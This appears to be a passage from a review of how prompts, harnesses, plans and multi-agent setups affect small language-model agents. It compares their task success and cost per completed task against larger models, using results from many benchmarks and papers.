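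*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compared each company's harness with METR's own simpler ones. Neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 did better than METR's harnesses, one of which is little more than a basic loop of action and result. The comparison measured the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

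Among harnesses that work properly, the choice usually changes a model's score by a few points, so a small model's win by that margin over a large model in another harness is weak evidence that the small model is better. A harness that cuts off answers or barely connects to the test can lower any model's score by tens of points. A dramatic improvement may therefore only mean that a faulty harness lowered the starting score.

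### Measuring help in units of training

A gain of ten points on one benchmark can be harder to achieve than a gain of ten on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computation spent on training a model to get the same improvement as a given technique provides. The calculation has four steps:

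1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation at which a model without the technique would reach that second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same number of tokens, so training computation was proportional to the number of parameters. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the 6.7B model with worked examples in its prompt beat the 175B model with none. Adding the examples therefore helped the smaller model more than increasing its training computation about 26 times would have. On two other tests, adding examples helped only about as much as doubling the training computation.

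Davidson and colleagues used results from other researchers' papers to estimate the gains from techniques published between about 2020 and 2023. On the benchmarks where they worked, most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Asking a model to reason step by step was equivalent to about a ninefold increase on some mathematics problems, but the gain was smaller on many other tests and with newer models. An agent harness that searches through possible actions let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt on short programming problems. If GPT-4 took ten times as much computation to train, that gain was equivalent to at least a tenfold increase. The researchers had too little data to estimate the gains from two other kinds of scaffolding.

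The estimates were rough even when they were made. Papers that introduce a technique tend to pick benchmarks on which it does well, and a large factor can also mean that extra training barely helps on that benchmark. One extrapolation put the gain from better training data and majority voting on a mathematics benchmark at a factor of 1.2 million, and the researchers call some of these figures implausible. No later survey seems to have made similar estimates for the agents of 2026, whose harnesses and skills are much more elaborate.

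Compute-equivalent gain also doesn't show whether a technique helps small models more than large ones. To find a lower bound on the gain, Davidson and colleagues look for a small model that beats a bigger one when only the small model uses the technique. Comparing Haiku with skills to Opus without them is uneven in the same way. Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step reasoning usually improves larger models more, so a technique can have a high compute-equivalent gain and still widen the gap.

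With the EffGen harness from the last section, a 7B model beat a 32B model without it. If Alibaba trained both sizes on the same amount of text, EffGen helped the 7B model more than using about 4.6 times (32 / 7) the training computation would have. But the gap between the two models was just as wide when both used EffGen.

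## When does structured prompting work for small models, and when does it backfire?

Better instructions and software help a small model most on repetitive work whose individual steps it can already manage, and only if they supply something the model lacks. Otherwise they often have no effect, and some make performance worse. One prompt that made agents plan before acting lowered an 8B model's score by 33 percentage points.

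### Tasks that repeat the same workflow

A harness can only contain what the cases have in common. To test whether varied work is harder to support, Yang and colleagues measured how much the workflow differed between cases within each of their seven business tasks. They ran a frontier model on every task, listed its tool calls in order, and compared each pair of lists by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other.

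In an invented example from the equipment task, one run reads messages, looks up prices, looks up the budget, sends a reply and writes the file. Another does the same but opens the reduction policy before replying. Inserting one call turns the first list of five calls into the second list of six. One insertion divided by the longer list's length of six gives a distance of about 0.17. Two runs with no tools in common have a distance of 1. A task's diversity is the average distance over all pairs of runs.

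The small models with adapted harnesses scored lower on tasks with more diverse workflows. The rank correlation across the seven tasks was −0.96, so only one neighbouring pair was out of order. Yang and colleagues conclude that adaptation is more effective on repetitive tasks, but the correlation uses the final score, not the gain from the new harness. Averaged over the three small models, the new harnesses added 22 points on equipment budgets, 39 on attendance records and 62 on sensor data, compared with 23 on the shop website and 11 on refactoring. The correlation between diversity and these gains is weak, between about −0.2 and 0.1 depending on which pair was out of order. Repetitive tasks end with higher scores partly because small models do better on some of them before any adaptation, averaging 55% on equipment budgets.

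Yang and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled test. They built versions of the attendance and budget tasks from different numbers of templates, each with its own workflow, such as tracking a total cost or drawing on an emergency fund. As the workflows became more varied, the score with an optimised harness fell from 89.1% to 68.0%. However, these are also final scores, and some of the added workflows may be harder.

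Worked examples in a prompt also depend on repetition. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a prompt whose examples cycle through a written thought, an action and its result, a pattern many agents still follow. On ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, Google's 540B PaLM model solved up to 71% of tasks with this prompt, but at most 45% without the thoughts in the examples.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, traced most of the performance to the similarity between the prompt's examples and the task. The ReAct prompt for ALFWorld contains two worked examples of the same kind of chore as the task. The researchers replaced them with examples of other chores, such as cooling an object when the task was to clean one, and kept the available actions and the rules of the simulated house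 the same.

| Model | Both examples match the task | One matches | Neither matches | One example of each of six chores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 28.3% | 1.6% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 17.9% | 5.2% | too long for the model |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 16.6% | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 60% | 6.6% | 50% |

Every model failed almost every task without a matching example. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% even when the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two. The content of the thoughts mattered much less. Replacing them with text that contained no information about the task left the two GPT-3.5 models within four points of their original scores and raised GPT-4's, though Claude 3 Opus dropped to 30%.

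These models are old, and newer ones may generalise better from examples. The last column also suggests that if a developer can list the kinds of case in advance, a prompt with an example of each does about as well as one written for a single kind. But Verma and colleagues always put the matching example last, the position that worked best. This approach does not help with refactoring requests, which are too varied to list.

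### Models that can already manage the steps

Ministral 3 8B, the weakest of the three small models in the business-task study, gained least from adapted harnesses. Its average score rose by 15.5 points, compared with 48.8 for Gemma 4 26B-A4B and 47.9 for Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B. The two larger gains are effectively tied, so only Ministral's result suggests that weaker models gain less. Ministral gained 63 points on attendance records but none on the stock alerts or the sensor data.

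Yang and colleagues attribute this to work that the harness can't do for the model. Writing browser tests takes programming skill, and the stock alerts require a model to keep track of a lot of text. The number of active parameters doesn't explain the difference, since Ministral has about twice as many as Gemma. In SkillsBench, the weakest model gained least from skills, which supports the idea that a model needs some minimum level of ability to benefit, but neither study locates that level precisely.

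The minimum model size has also changed over time. In 2022, Yao and colleagues tested smaller PaLM models on HotpotQA, a test whose questions draw on multiple articles. They compared four prompting methods: answering directly, reasoning first, searching without reasoning, and ReAct, which combines reasoning and searching. ReAct performed worst with the 8B and 62B models. The researchers attributed this to small models' difficulty in learning both reasoning and acting from a few examples.

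They then fine-tuned both models on 3,000 successful runs for each method, and the combined method became the best. The fine-tuned 8B model beat the prompted 62B model, and the fine-tuned 62B model beat the prompted 540B model, whichever of the four prompts the larger model used. Developers now train even small models to call tools, so a 2026 model already has much of what the 8B PaLM model could not learn from its prompt.

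Some small models can work out roughly what to do but can't write it in the required form. In Verma and colleagues' tests, Claude 3 Haiku produced no valid actions. Specific instructions on how to write actions helped the two larger Claude models but not Haiku.

*Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) measured the effect of such failures on 20 requests about Java programs, such as tracing how a user's input reaches a database call. Joern, a program-analysis tool, can answer these requests, but it has its own obscure query language. In one set-up, the model wrote the query itself. In the other, it filled in a short form with fields such as the type of query, the starting point and the end point, and ordinary code turned the form into a query. The model had up to three tries and received an error message after each failed one.

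| Model | Correct, writing the query | Correct, filling in the form | Gain | Runs with a usable form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 3.3 points | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 15.0 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 5.0 | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | 55.0% | 25.0 | 100% |

The form was supposed to make the job easier, and it did for the large models. The small models failed to produce a usable form in 35% and 47% of runs. They improved by only two or three runs out of 60, so they may not have improved at all. The form therefore widened the large model's lead from about 12 points to 23 in the Qwen family and from zero to 20 in the Llama family.

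When the small models produced a usable form, their answers were about as good as the large models'. They were right in 54% (Qwen) and 66% (Llama) of those runs, compared with 58% and 55% for the large models. Narasimhan suggests enforcing the format in software but did not test it. Constrained decoding does this by blocking any token that would break the format. It would probably recover some of the lost runs, but not all, because the small models may have managed the form mainly on the easier requests.

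The four models date from 2024, and format failures have since become rarer. On the AgentFloor benchmark in 2026, the small Gemma 4 E4B passed 96% of single tool calls, which also require a fixed format.

Narasimhan also tried an agent that could call Joern's functions step by step. It did worse than the other two methods on all three models with usable results. The two small models often stopped after about three steps, before gathering enough information, and each got 15% of requests right.

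### Supplying what the model lacks

Malay, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, tested how much a good plan helps. Their benchmark has 1,150 office tasks that experts wrote for simulated company systems. Programs check the final state of the databases, including whether the agent broke a company rule. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 37.4% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 reached 51.1% in later runs listed in Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA*.

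One task shows what a plan can add. The agent must find a help article for a support case, attach it and email the customer a solution. Company policy requires the label "suggested" on articles found by automated search. The request doesn't include the customer's email address, so the agent has to trace it from the case to a contact and then to a user account. One agent used the wrong label and never found the address.

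Malay and colleagues gave three weaker models a plan for each task in the three hardest areas (customer service, IT support and human resources). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one set of plans, and the experts who designed the tasks wrote the other. Sonnet also attempted the tasks under the same conditions. The table shows results averaged over the three areas.

| Model that carries out the task | No plan | Plan by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Plan by an expert |
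|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 5.5% | 16.2% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6.6% | 14.9% | 29.3% |
| Kimi K2 (about 1,000B) | 9.2% | 18.3% | 35.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (size undisclosed) | 18.6% | 26.7% | 48.5% |
| Sonnet's lead over Qwen3 4B | 13.1 points | 10.5 points | 16.2 points |

In individual areas, the expert plans added 14 to 35 points to the three weaker models and 5 to 13 to Sonnet. Even the automatic plans roughly tripled the 4B model's success rate. With an expert plan, the 4B model beat the 30B model and came within three points of Kimi K2, which has about 250 times as many parameters. Malay and colleagues suggest that small models follow instructions more literally, while larger ones are more likely to depart from a plan. But with the same plans, Sonnet finished 16 points ahead of the 4B model, a wider lead than without them. The 30B model may have lost to the 4B model simply because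 it is a mixture-of-experts model with only about 3B active parameters.

The expert plans also differ from the fixed plan in the equipment harness because each was written for a single task, by an expert who had first carried it out by hand. The plans relied only on the request, the tools and the policies, which the model also had, so they added no facts, but they worked out what the rules meant in that particular case. An expert would have to repeat this work for every new case, so the 14 to 35 points are a ceiling on what better planning could achieve rather than a gain that a company could expect from a better prompt. Even with these plans, the 4B model failed two-thirds of the tasks.

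Help does little when it targets a weakness the model doesn't have. Hiding unneeded tools was part of what helped Gemma on the equipment task. Malay and colleagues tested the reverse on Sonnet 4.5 by adding 5, 10 or 15 plausible but irrelevant tools. Its success rate rose by 0.1 to 2.4 points, so a shorter list would probably not have helped it. They did not repeat the test with a small model.

Adding one sentence to the prompt can be enough when it addresses the cause of the failure. On AgentFloor's purchasing task, Ministral 3 8B called the right tools in the right order but then wrote its answer as ordinary text, so it scored zero in five runs. When Karmakar and Chatterjee added "you MUST call submit_decision" to the prompt, the model passed all five. The same sentence didn't help Gemma 4 26B-A4B, Qwen3 32B, GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini, which all stayed at zero out of five because they failed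 before they had anything to submit.

### Prompts and settings that lower scores

All four models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested did worse with a more elaborate prompt, which they had expected to help generally. The prompt divided the work into three phases (plan, execute and submit) because agents often gave up early.

| Model | Change in overall success |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | −5 points |
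| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | −6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | −14 |
| Ministral 3 8B | −33 |

Ministral normally passed 55% of its runs, so it lost more than half of its successes. The cause was one line in the planning phase, "Do NOT call any tools yet", which was meant to prevent early stopping but increased it. The model followed the instruction, wrote a careful plan as ordinary text and never moved on to the execution phase. Text without a tool call normally ends the run, so a prompt that asks for it in the first turn makes the model more likely to stop there.

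Planning first can help. Malay and colleagues' software requested a plan in a separate call, then started a normal loop with the plan in the prompt, so the model did not have to decide when to switch from planning to acting. With plans it had written itself, Sonnet 4.5 gained 5 to 11 points in each area. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a developer who wants a small model to plan first would be wise to let the software handle the switch.

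Turning off reasoning raised Qwen3 32B's success on chains of two tool calls by 12 points, but lowered the 14B model's by 12 and the 8B model's by 9. Karmakar and Chatterjee infer that the smaller models needed the reasoning to work out the chain, while the 32B model could do so without it and, with reasoning on, used up its output limit unnecessarily. Doubling the number of steps allowed raised GPT-5's success on the purchasing task from one run in nine to four in nine. It made no difference on the nine other tasks in the two hardest tiers, because GPT-5 had been abandoning them well before the limit.

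They conclude that the gap on long planning tasks depends on interventions as well as model size. The evidence is thin, because the extra sentence and the extra steps each helped only one model, and both did so on the same purchasing task.

Yang and colleagues also found that a harness tuned to one small model does not transfer cleanly to another. On the browser tests, Ministral had trouble with the file-editing tool, so its harness had new tools instead of the extra instructions and check used for Gemma. A company that switches from one small model to another should therefore expect to repeat the tuning, since the old prompt may not suit the new model.

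### Dividing the work among several agents

Teams of agents are the most elaborate kind of structure, and their results depend heavily on the task. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. In the first kind, a manager assigned work and combined the results. In the second, the agents debated as equals. The third mixed these two approaches, and in the fourth the agents worked separately and software merged their answers. Teams and single agents had the same total number of turns, so each team member had fewer than a single agent.

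| Benchmark | Single agent | Highest reported team score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +2.9 points |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0% | +0.6 |
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −1.1 |
| Sequential planning (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −22.2 |
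| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +3.5 |

On the planning benchmark, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 22 to 40 points, or 39% to 70% in relative terms. The tasks come from the game Minecraft, and each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it in three turns. A managed team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting job was necessary, and spent its turns on messages instead of the task.

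Financial analysis divides naturally among agents. One can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the manager then combines their findings.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is roughly proportional to 0.040 − 0.236 × P, where P is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations above the average. The effect turns negative when P exceeds 0.17, a success rate of about 45%. But the 0.040 has a 95% range from −0.074 to 0.155, so the turning point could be well above or below 45%. The table fits this rule only loosely, since Workbench gained slightly despite a single-agent success rate far above 45%, and the two benchmarks with the lowest single-agent scores gained almost nothing.

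Small models are more likely to fall below 45%, where the rule favours teams, but Kim and colleagues tested only commercial models. Other evidence is discouraging, as none of Yang and colleagues' successful harnesses used several agents. They suspect this is because small models are poor at keeping track of other agents' progress, though the optimiser may also have been bad at designing teams.

Splitting a task among separate agents can hurt even a strong model. When Malay and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write a plan and carry it out in a single loop, it averaged 26.7% in the three hardest areas. When the software split the plan into subtasks and started a new agent for each one, the average fell to 18.2%, slightly below the score with no plan. Each step in these tasks depends on records that earlier steps have changed, and starting a new agent for each subtask breaks the continuity between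 steps.

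## When is the smaller model the cheaper way to finish a task?

A small model is usually cheaper when the task is short, or when the model gets nearly every step right and its failures are easy to detect and retry. On long tasks, it can cost more in total than a large model priced ten times as high per call, because failed attempts cost money too.

### From cost per call to cost per completed task

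Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, recommend comparing models by the resources they use per completed task, including those used in failed attempts. They liken this to comparing delivery services per delivered parcel instead of per vehicle.

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step costs c, the model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the attempt. An attempt costs c × n and succeeds with probability pⁿ, as in the earlier discussion of long tasks. An agent that retries until it succeeds needs 1/pⁿ attempts on average, so

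cost per completed task = c × n / pⁿ

A small model with cost c₁ and reliability p₁ ties with a large one with c₂ and p₂ when these costs are equal. The n cancels, which leaves (p₂/p₁)ⁿ = c₂/c₁. Taking logarithms gives the crossover length:

n = ln(c₂/c₁) / ln(p₂/p₁)

With per-step reliabilities of 95% and 99% and a tenfold difference in cost, the two models break even at 2.303 / 0.0412, or about 56 steps. The table uses a cost of 1 cent per step for the small model and 10 cents for the large one.

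| Steps | Small model: attempts per success | Small model: cost per success | Large model: attempts per success | Large model: cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | $0.06 | 1.1 | $0.53 |
| 20 | 2.8 | $0.56 | 1.2 | $2.45 |
| 56 | 17.7 | $9.90 | 1.8 | $9.83 |
| 100 | 169 | $169 | 2.7 | $27 |

In this example, the task length at which the small model stops being cheaper depends much more on its reliability than on its price. Halving the price would increase that length from 56 steps to 73, while a better prompt that raised reliability from 95% to 97% per step would increase it to 113.

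The formula includes the cost of all n steps for every failed attempt, as if nobody noticed the failure until the end. Siraj and Barbati call this the cautious case. If the harness stops an attempt at the first mistake, failures cost less, which mostly helps the model that fails more often. For the two models above, this moves the crossover from 56 steps to about 81.

Checking the results has the opposite effect. At 56 steps the small model fails about 17 times for each success, but the formula assumes that finding the successful attempt is free. Lecture slides from UT Austin add the cost of human review and rework to the bill, then divide by the number of results that pass a quality check. If reviewing each attempt costs $1.20, the price of a few minutes of a person's time, the two models cost the same at 20 steps.

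A small model can't reliably do this checking itself. In Suvarna and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-9B solved one command-line task in one of 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful.

A limit on retries reduces the number of tasks completed but not the cost per success, because it cuts spending and successes in the same proportion. With at most three attempts at a 20-step task, the small model finishes 74% of tasks and the large one 99%. Some actions, such as sending a payment, allow only one attempt. If that attempt must succeed 90% of the time, the small model, with 95% reliability per step, can handle at most two steps, and the large model, with 99%, can handle ten.

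### A pilot with 15 models

Siraj and Barbati tested the formula on 15 open models with 0.6B to 27B parameters, running each on a single graphics card and measuring the card's energy use at every step. In the first of two artificial tasks, the agent keeps the running total of an order as items come and go. In the second, a customer with five orders asks for one change at a time, such as adding two mugs "to that same order", and the agent must reply with the correct tool call. Each model did 15 runs of 150 steps on each task. A run counted as a success at a given length if every step up to that point was correct.

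The most reliable model made about one mistake in 2,000 steps on the first task and one in 80 on the second. The model that used the least energy per completed task changed with length, and changed much sooner on the harder task:

| Model | Running total: lengths at which it used least energy | Tool calls: lengths at which it used least energy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1–2 steps | 1–4 steps |
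| Qwen3 1.7B | | 5 to about 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 to about 100 | |
| Ministral 3 3B | | about 20 to 30 |
| Ministral 3 8B | | about 30 to 55 |
| Qwen3 8B | over about 100 | |
| Qwen3.8 27B | | over about 55 |

When keeping a running total over 20 steps, Llama 3.2 3B used 0.39 kilojoules per completed task, about a tenth of the 4.2 that Qwen3.8 27B used. At 100 steps, Qwen3 1.7B used 39 kilojoules per completed task, almost four times the 10.4 that Qwen3 8B used. Small models also lost some of their advantage during a run, because over 150 steps energy use per step rose up to fourfold for the smallest models but by a quarter or less for the largest.

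Siraj and Barbati observed 88 crossovers between pairs of models. The formula's prediction fell within the 95% interval of the observed crossover in 72 of them, with a median error of nine steps on the first task and four on the second. This is limited support because they estimated each model's reliability from the same runs in which they observed the crossovers, and they haven't yet tested the formula's predictions on new data. With only 15 runs per model, some of the intervals are also very wide, such as 23 to 88 steps for Ministral 3 8B and Qwen3.8 27B on tool calls.

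The task length at which a larger model becomes the better choice can differ for energy, money and time. In running totals, Qwen3 8B took less time than Llama 3.2 3B from 83 steps onward, but used less energy only from 94. Between 83 and 94 steps, the better choice depends on whether the user cares more about speed or energy.

When the agent had only one attempt and needed a 90% chance of success, no model could handle more than about nine tool calls. Siraj and Barbati recommend changing such a task, for instance by having a person confirm each irreversible step, instead of looking for a better model.

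### What the savings look like at real prices

On the AgentFloor benchmark, Gemma 4 26B-A4B and GPT-5 both passed about 60% of their runs. Karmakar and Chatterjee estimate that each passed task cost $0.0022 with Gemma and $0.0327 with GPT-5, about 15 times as much. The Gemma figure assumes a Mac that costs $0.50 an hour, and the GPT-5 figure uses OpenAI's list prices from April 2026. If Gemma runs on a rented cloud GPU at $2.50 an hour, GPT-5 costs three times as much per passed task. That may understate Gemma's advantage, because the estimate appears to assume that Gemma runs no faster on the cloud GPU than on the Mac.

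Both estimates for Gemma also count only the 16 seconds of computing per passed task, though the owner pays for idle hours too. With idle time included, the same calculation makes GPT-5 cheaper if the Mac is idle more than about 93% of the time, or if the cloud GPU is idle more than about two-thirds of the time.

Adapting a harness adds a one-off cost. Yang and colleagues gave each automatic search a budget of $20 and calculated that the savings cover this after 13 uses on average, at the prices Google and Amazon charge for running the models. The number varies widely by task. On the equipment task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.219 per case and Gemma with its new harness cost $0.017, so recovering $20 takes about 100 cases. On stock alerts, where Gemini cost $5.79 per case, it takes four. Each harness was the best of three searches, and counting all three triples these numbers. They also leave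 out the work of preparing test cases with known answers.

Stock alerts also show that cost per success can be misleading when it leaves out the cost of checking. In the generic harness, Gemma cost four cents per attempt and succeeded 5% of the time, or $0.82 per success, compared with $6.67 for Gemini. But if checking each attempt cost more than about 31 cents, Gemini would be cheaper. Gemma's figure also depends on every retry having an independent 5% chance of success. If the model fails the same cases every time, retrying them adds cost without producing more successes.

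*Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) gives an example in which better prompting made a cheaper model worthwhile. An automatic search looked for the cheapest way to answer customer-support tickets with Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5, set to low effort, got 98.9% of the tickets used in the search right at 2.6 cents each. Claude Sonnet 5 cost 1 cent per ticket but got only 88.9% right. Choosing Sonnet would save 1.6 cents per ticket but add ten failures per hundred, so it would be cheaper overall only if fixing a failed ticket cost less than 16 cents. The search then added routing rules and a reminder about the refund limit to Sonnet's prompt, which raised its accuracy to 98.9% at the same price.

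On 14 tickets that the search had not used, the tuned Sonnet scored 90.5%, and the older Opus 4.8 that the company started with scored 78.6%. Sonnet cost about a fifth as much. Those percentages fit 38 and 33 successes in 42 attempts, so the lead could be luck. The post gives no score for Opus 5 on the unseen tickets, so it's unclear whether Sonnet really matched it.

Martin also recommends testing a stronger model at a lower effort setting before assuming a weaker one is cheaper. On a coding benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort matched the older Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. Part of that saving came from a lower price for rereading text, but Martin estimates Fable 5.1 would have been about 40% cheaper even at the old prices.

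### The argument for small models by default

Belcak and colleagues argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that small models are capable enough for most of the calls an agent makes, better suited to them, and cheaper. They reason that most calls are narrow and repetitive, and that a long prompt already confines a general-purpose model to a small part of what it can do. The software that reads the output needs a single fixed format, which a developer can cheaply train a small model to produce. A company can get the training data by logging its agents' calls, then fine-tune a small model on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. Belcak and colleagues estimate that running a 7B model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one of 70B to 175B.

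One of the main objections they list is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. They reply that a small model can be fine-tuned for the task or given more time to reason, and that agents break complex problems into subtasks too simple to need a large model's broader understanding. The point about fine-tuning and reasoning time is only partly convincing, because large models improve with both too, and they kept most of their lead when both sizes received the same training. But a small model only has to do the job well enough, which is much easier than beating the large one.

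The second part fits the crossover formula well, as long as something checks each subtask. With the prices in the first table, a 60-step task costs about $13 per success with the small model and $11 with the large one. If the harness can split the task into six ten-step parts, and check and repeat each part separately, the cost falls to $1.00 with the small model and $6.63 with the large one. These savings require free, accurate checks and separable parts. Splitting the work lowered success on the office and Minecraft tasks described earlier, where each step depended on the ones before.

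Another objection is that large models may still be cheaper to run because their providers serve many customers at once. A company with its own specialised model may struggle to keep the hardware busy, and it has to pay people to maintain it. Belcak and colleagues accept that this view is valid and that the answer varies by case, but they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to favour small models. They seem right to hedge, since the saving at AgentFloor's prices depends heavily on how busy the machine is.

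They recommend combining small models with a large one that the system calls sparingly when an agent needs general reasoning or open conversation.

### A large model with small helpers

A large model working alone rereads its entire history at every step, so a 100-step task means paying for 100 increasingly long prompts. Much of that history is search results and test logs. A helper agent can run the searches and tests in a separate history and send back only a short report.

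Gu and Lin (2026), in *Delegent*, tested this by modifying Claude Code. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, whose size is undisclosed, led every task and wrote the final code. Claude Code already lets the main model start helpers, but these normally run on the same expensive model. Gu and Lin replaced them with Qwen3.8-27B or the 2B model MiniCPM5, without any fine-tuning. They also added a short instruction telling Sol to hand over work that needs many tool calls and keep its own tool use to a few checks. They ran each combination on 50 long programming tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE:

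| Helper model | Solved, without the instruction | Sol's cost, without the instruction | Solved, with the instruction | Sol's cost, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 | 100% | 34 | 60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 55% | 29 | 33% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 22 | 51% | 30 | 34% |

The instruction and the 27B Qwen helper together cut the cost per task from $2.11 to $0.70, with the same number of tasks solved. The instruction alone cut the cost to 60% of the original, so the small model accounts for only about two-fifths of the saving. Sol with the instruction and its own helpers also solved five more tasks than Sol with Qwen, though with 50 tasks that could be chance. This narrows the gap in the fairest comparison, the cost per solved task, which was about $1.86 for the all-Sol version and $1.39 for the version with Qwen, including a commercial price for running Qwen.

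The instruction mattered most for the weaker helper, the 2B model. Without it, Sol solved seven fewer tasks with that model than in the normal set-up. Neither small model could replace Sol. On 30 of the tasks, the 27B model solved five by itself and the 2B model solved none.

A small model working alone loses its cost advantage as tasks get longer, but small helpers save more on longer tasks. Across three coding benchmarks, the median cost with helpers was about 60% of the cost without them on tasks that took Sol fewer than 25 calls alone, and about a quarter on tasks that took more than 200. Using helpers takes longer, though. With the 27B helper, the median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes instead of 25.

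Fine-tuning is another way to get a capable helper. In *Terminus-4B*, Garg, Nitin and Huang trained a 4B Qwen3 model to run terminal commands for a larger coding agent. Using this helper cut the main agent's token use by up to about 30% compared with having no helper, without lowering its performance on SWE-Bench Pro or an internal benchmark. That figure excludes the tokens the helper used. The trained model often did better as a helper than much larger commercial models.

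### A small model that asks a larger one for advice

The opposite arrangement puts the cheaper model in charge. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* describes how this works on its platform. The cheaper model, called the executor, does the task and can call a stronger model, the advisor, like any other tool. The software sends the whole conversation to the advisor, which has no tools and returns a plan or a correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long. The executor then continues the task with the advice in its history.

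Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 41.2% of BrowseComp questions with Claude Opus 4.6 as its advisor, up from 19.7% alone. With the advisor, Haiku scored 29% lower than the mid-priced Sonnet 4.6 but cost 85% less per question, or about a fifth as much per correct answer. On a set of software bugs in nine programming languages, Sonnet scored 2.7 points higher with the advisor and cost 11.9% less. Those differences may not be due to the advisor alone, because Sonnet used its reasoning mode only when working without the advisor, and only the advised version received a special prompt. The announcement gives no scores for Opus working alone, so it doesn't show how much performance a company gives up by not using Opus throughout.

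This design depends on the cheaper model recognising when it needs help. In Anthropic's tests, reminding Haiku to consult the advisor if it hadn't done so in its first turn raised its success rate by about seven points. The same reminder made no measurable difference to Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's success rate. Reminders could also come too early. A reminder at the second turn was associated with a drop of three to four points on jobs where the executor would normally first ask at the seventh turn or later.

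Suvarna and colleagues' results suggest that small models are especially poor at judging whether they will succeed at a task. Before starting each of 100 command-line tasks, the models estimated their chance of success. GLM-5.2 overestimated its chance by 13 percentage points on average, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder benchmark, Qwen estimated an 88% chance of success on a task that it then failed in all 32 attempts.
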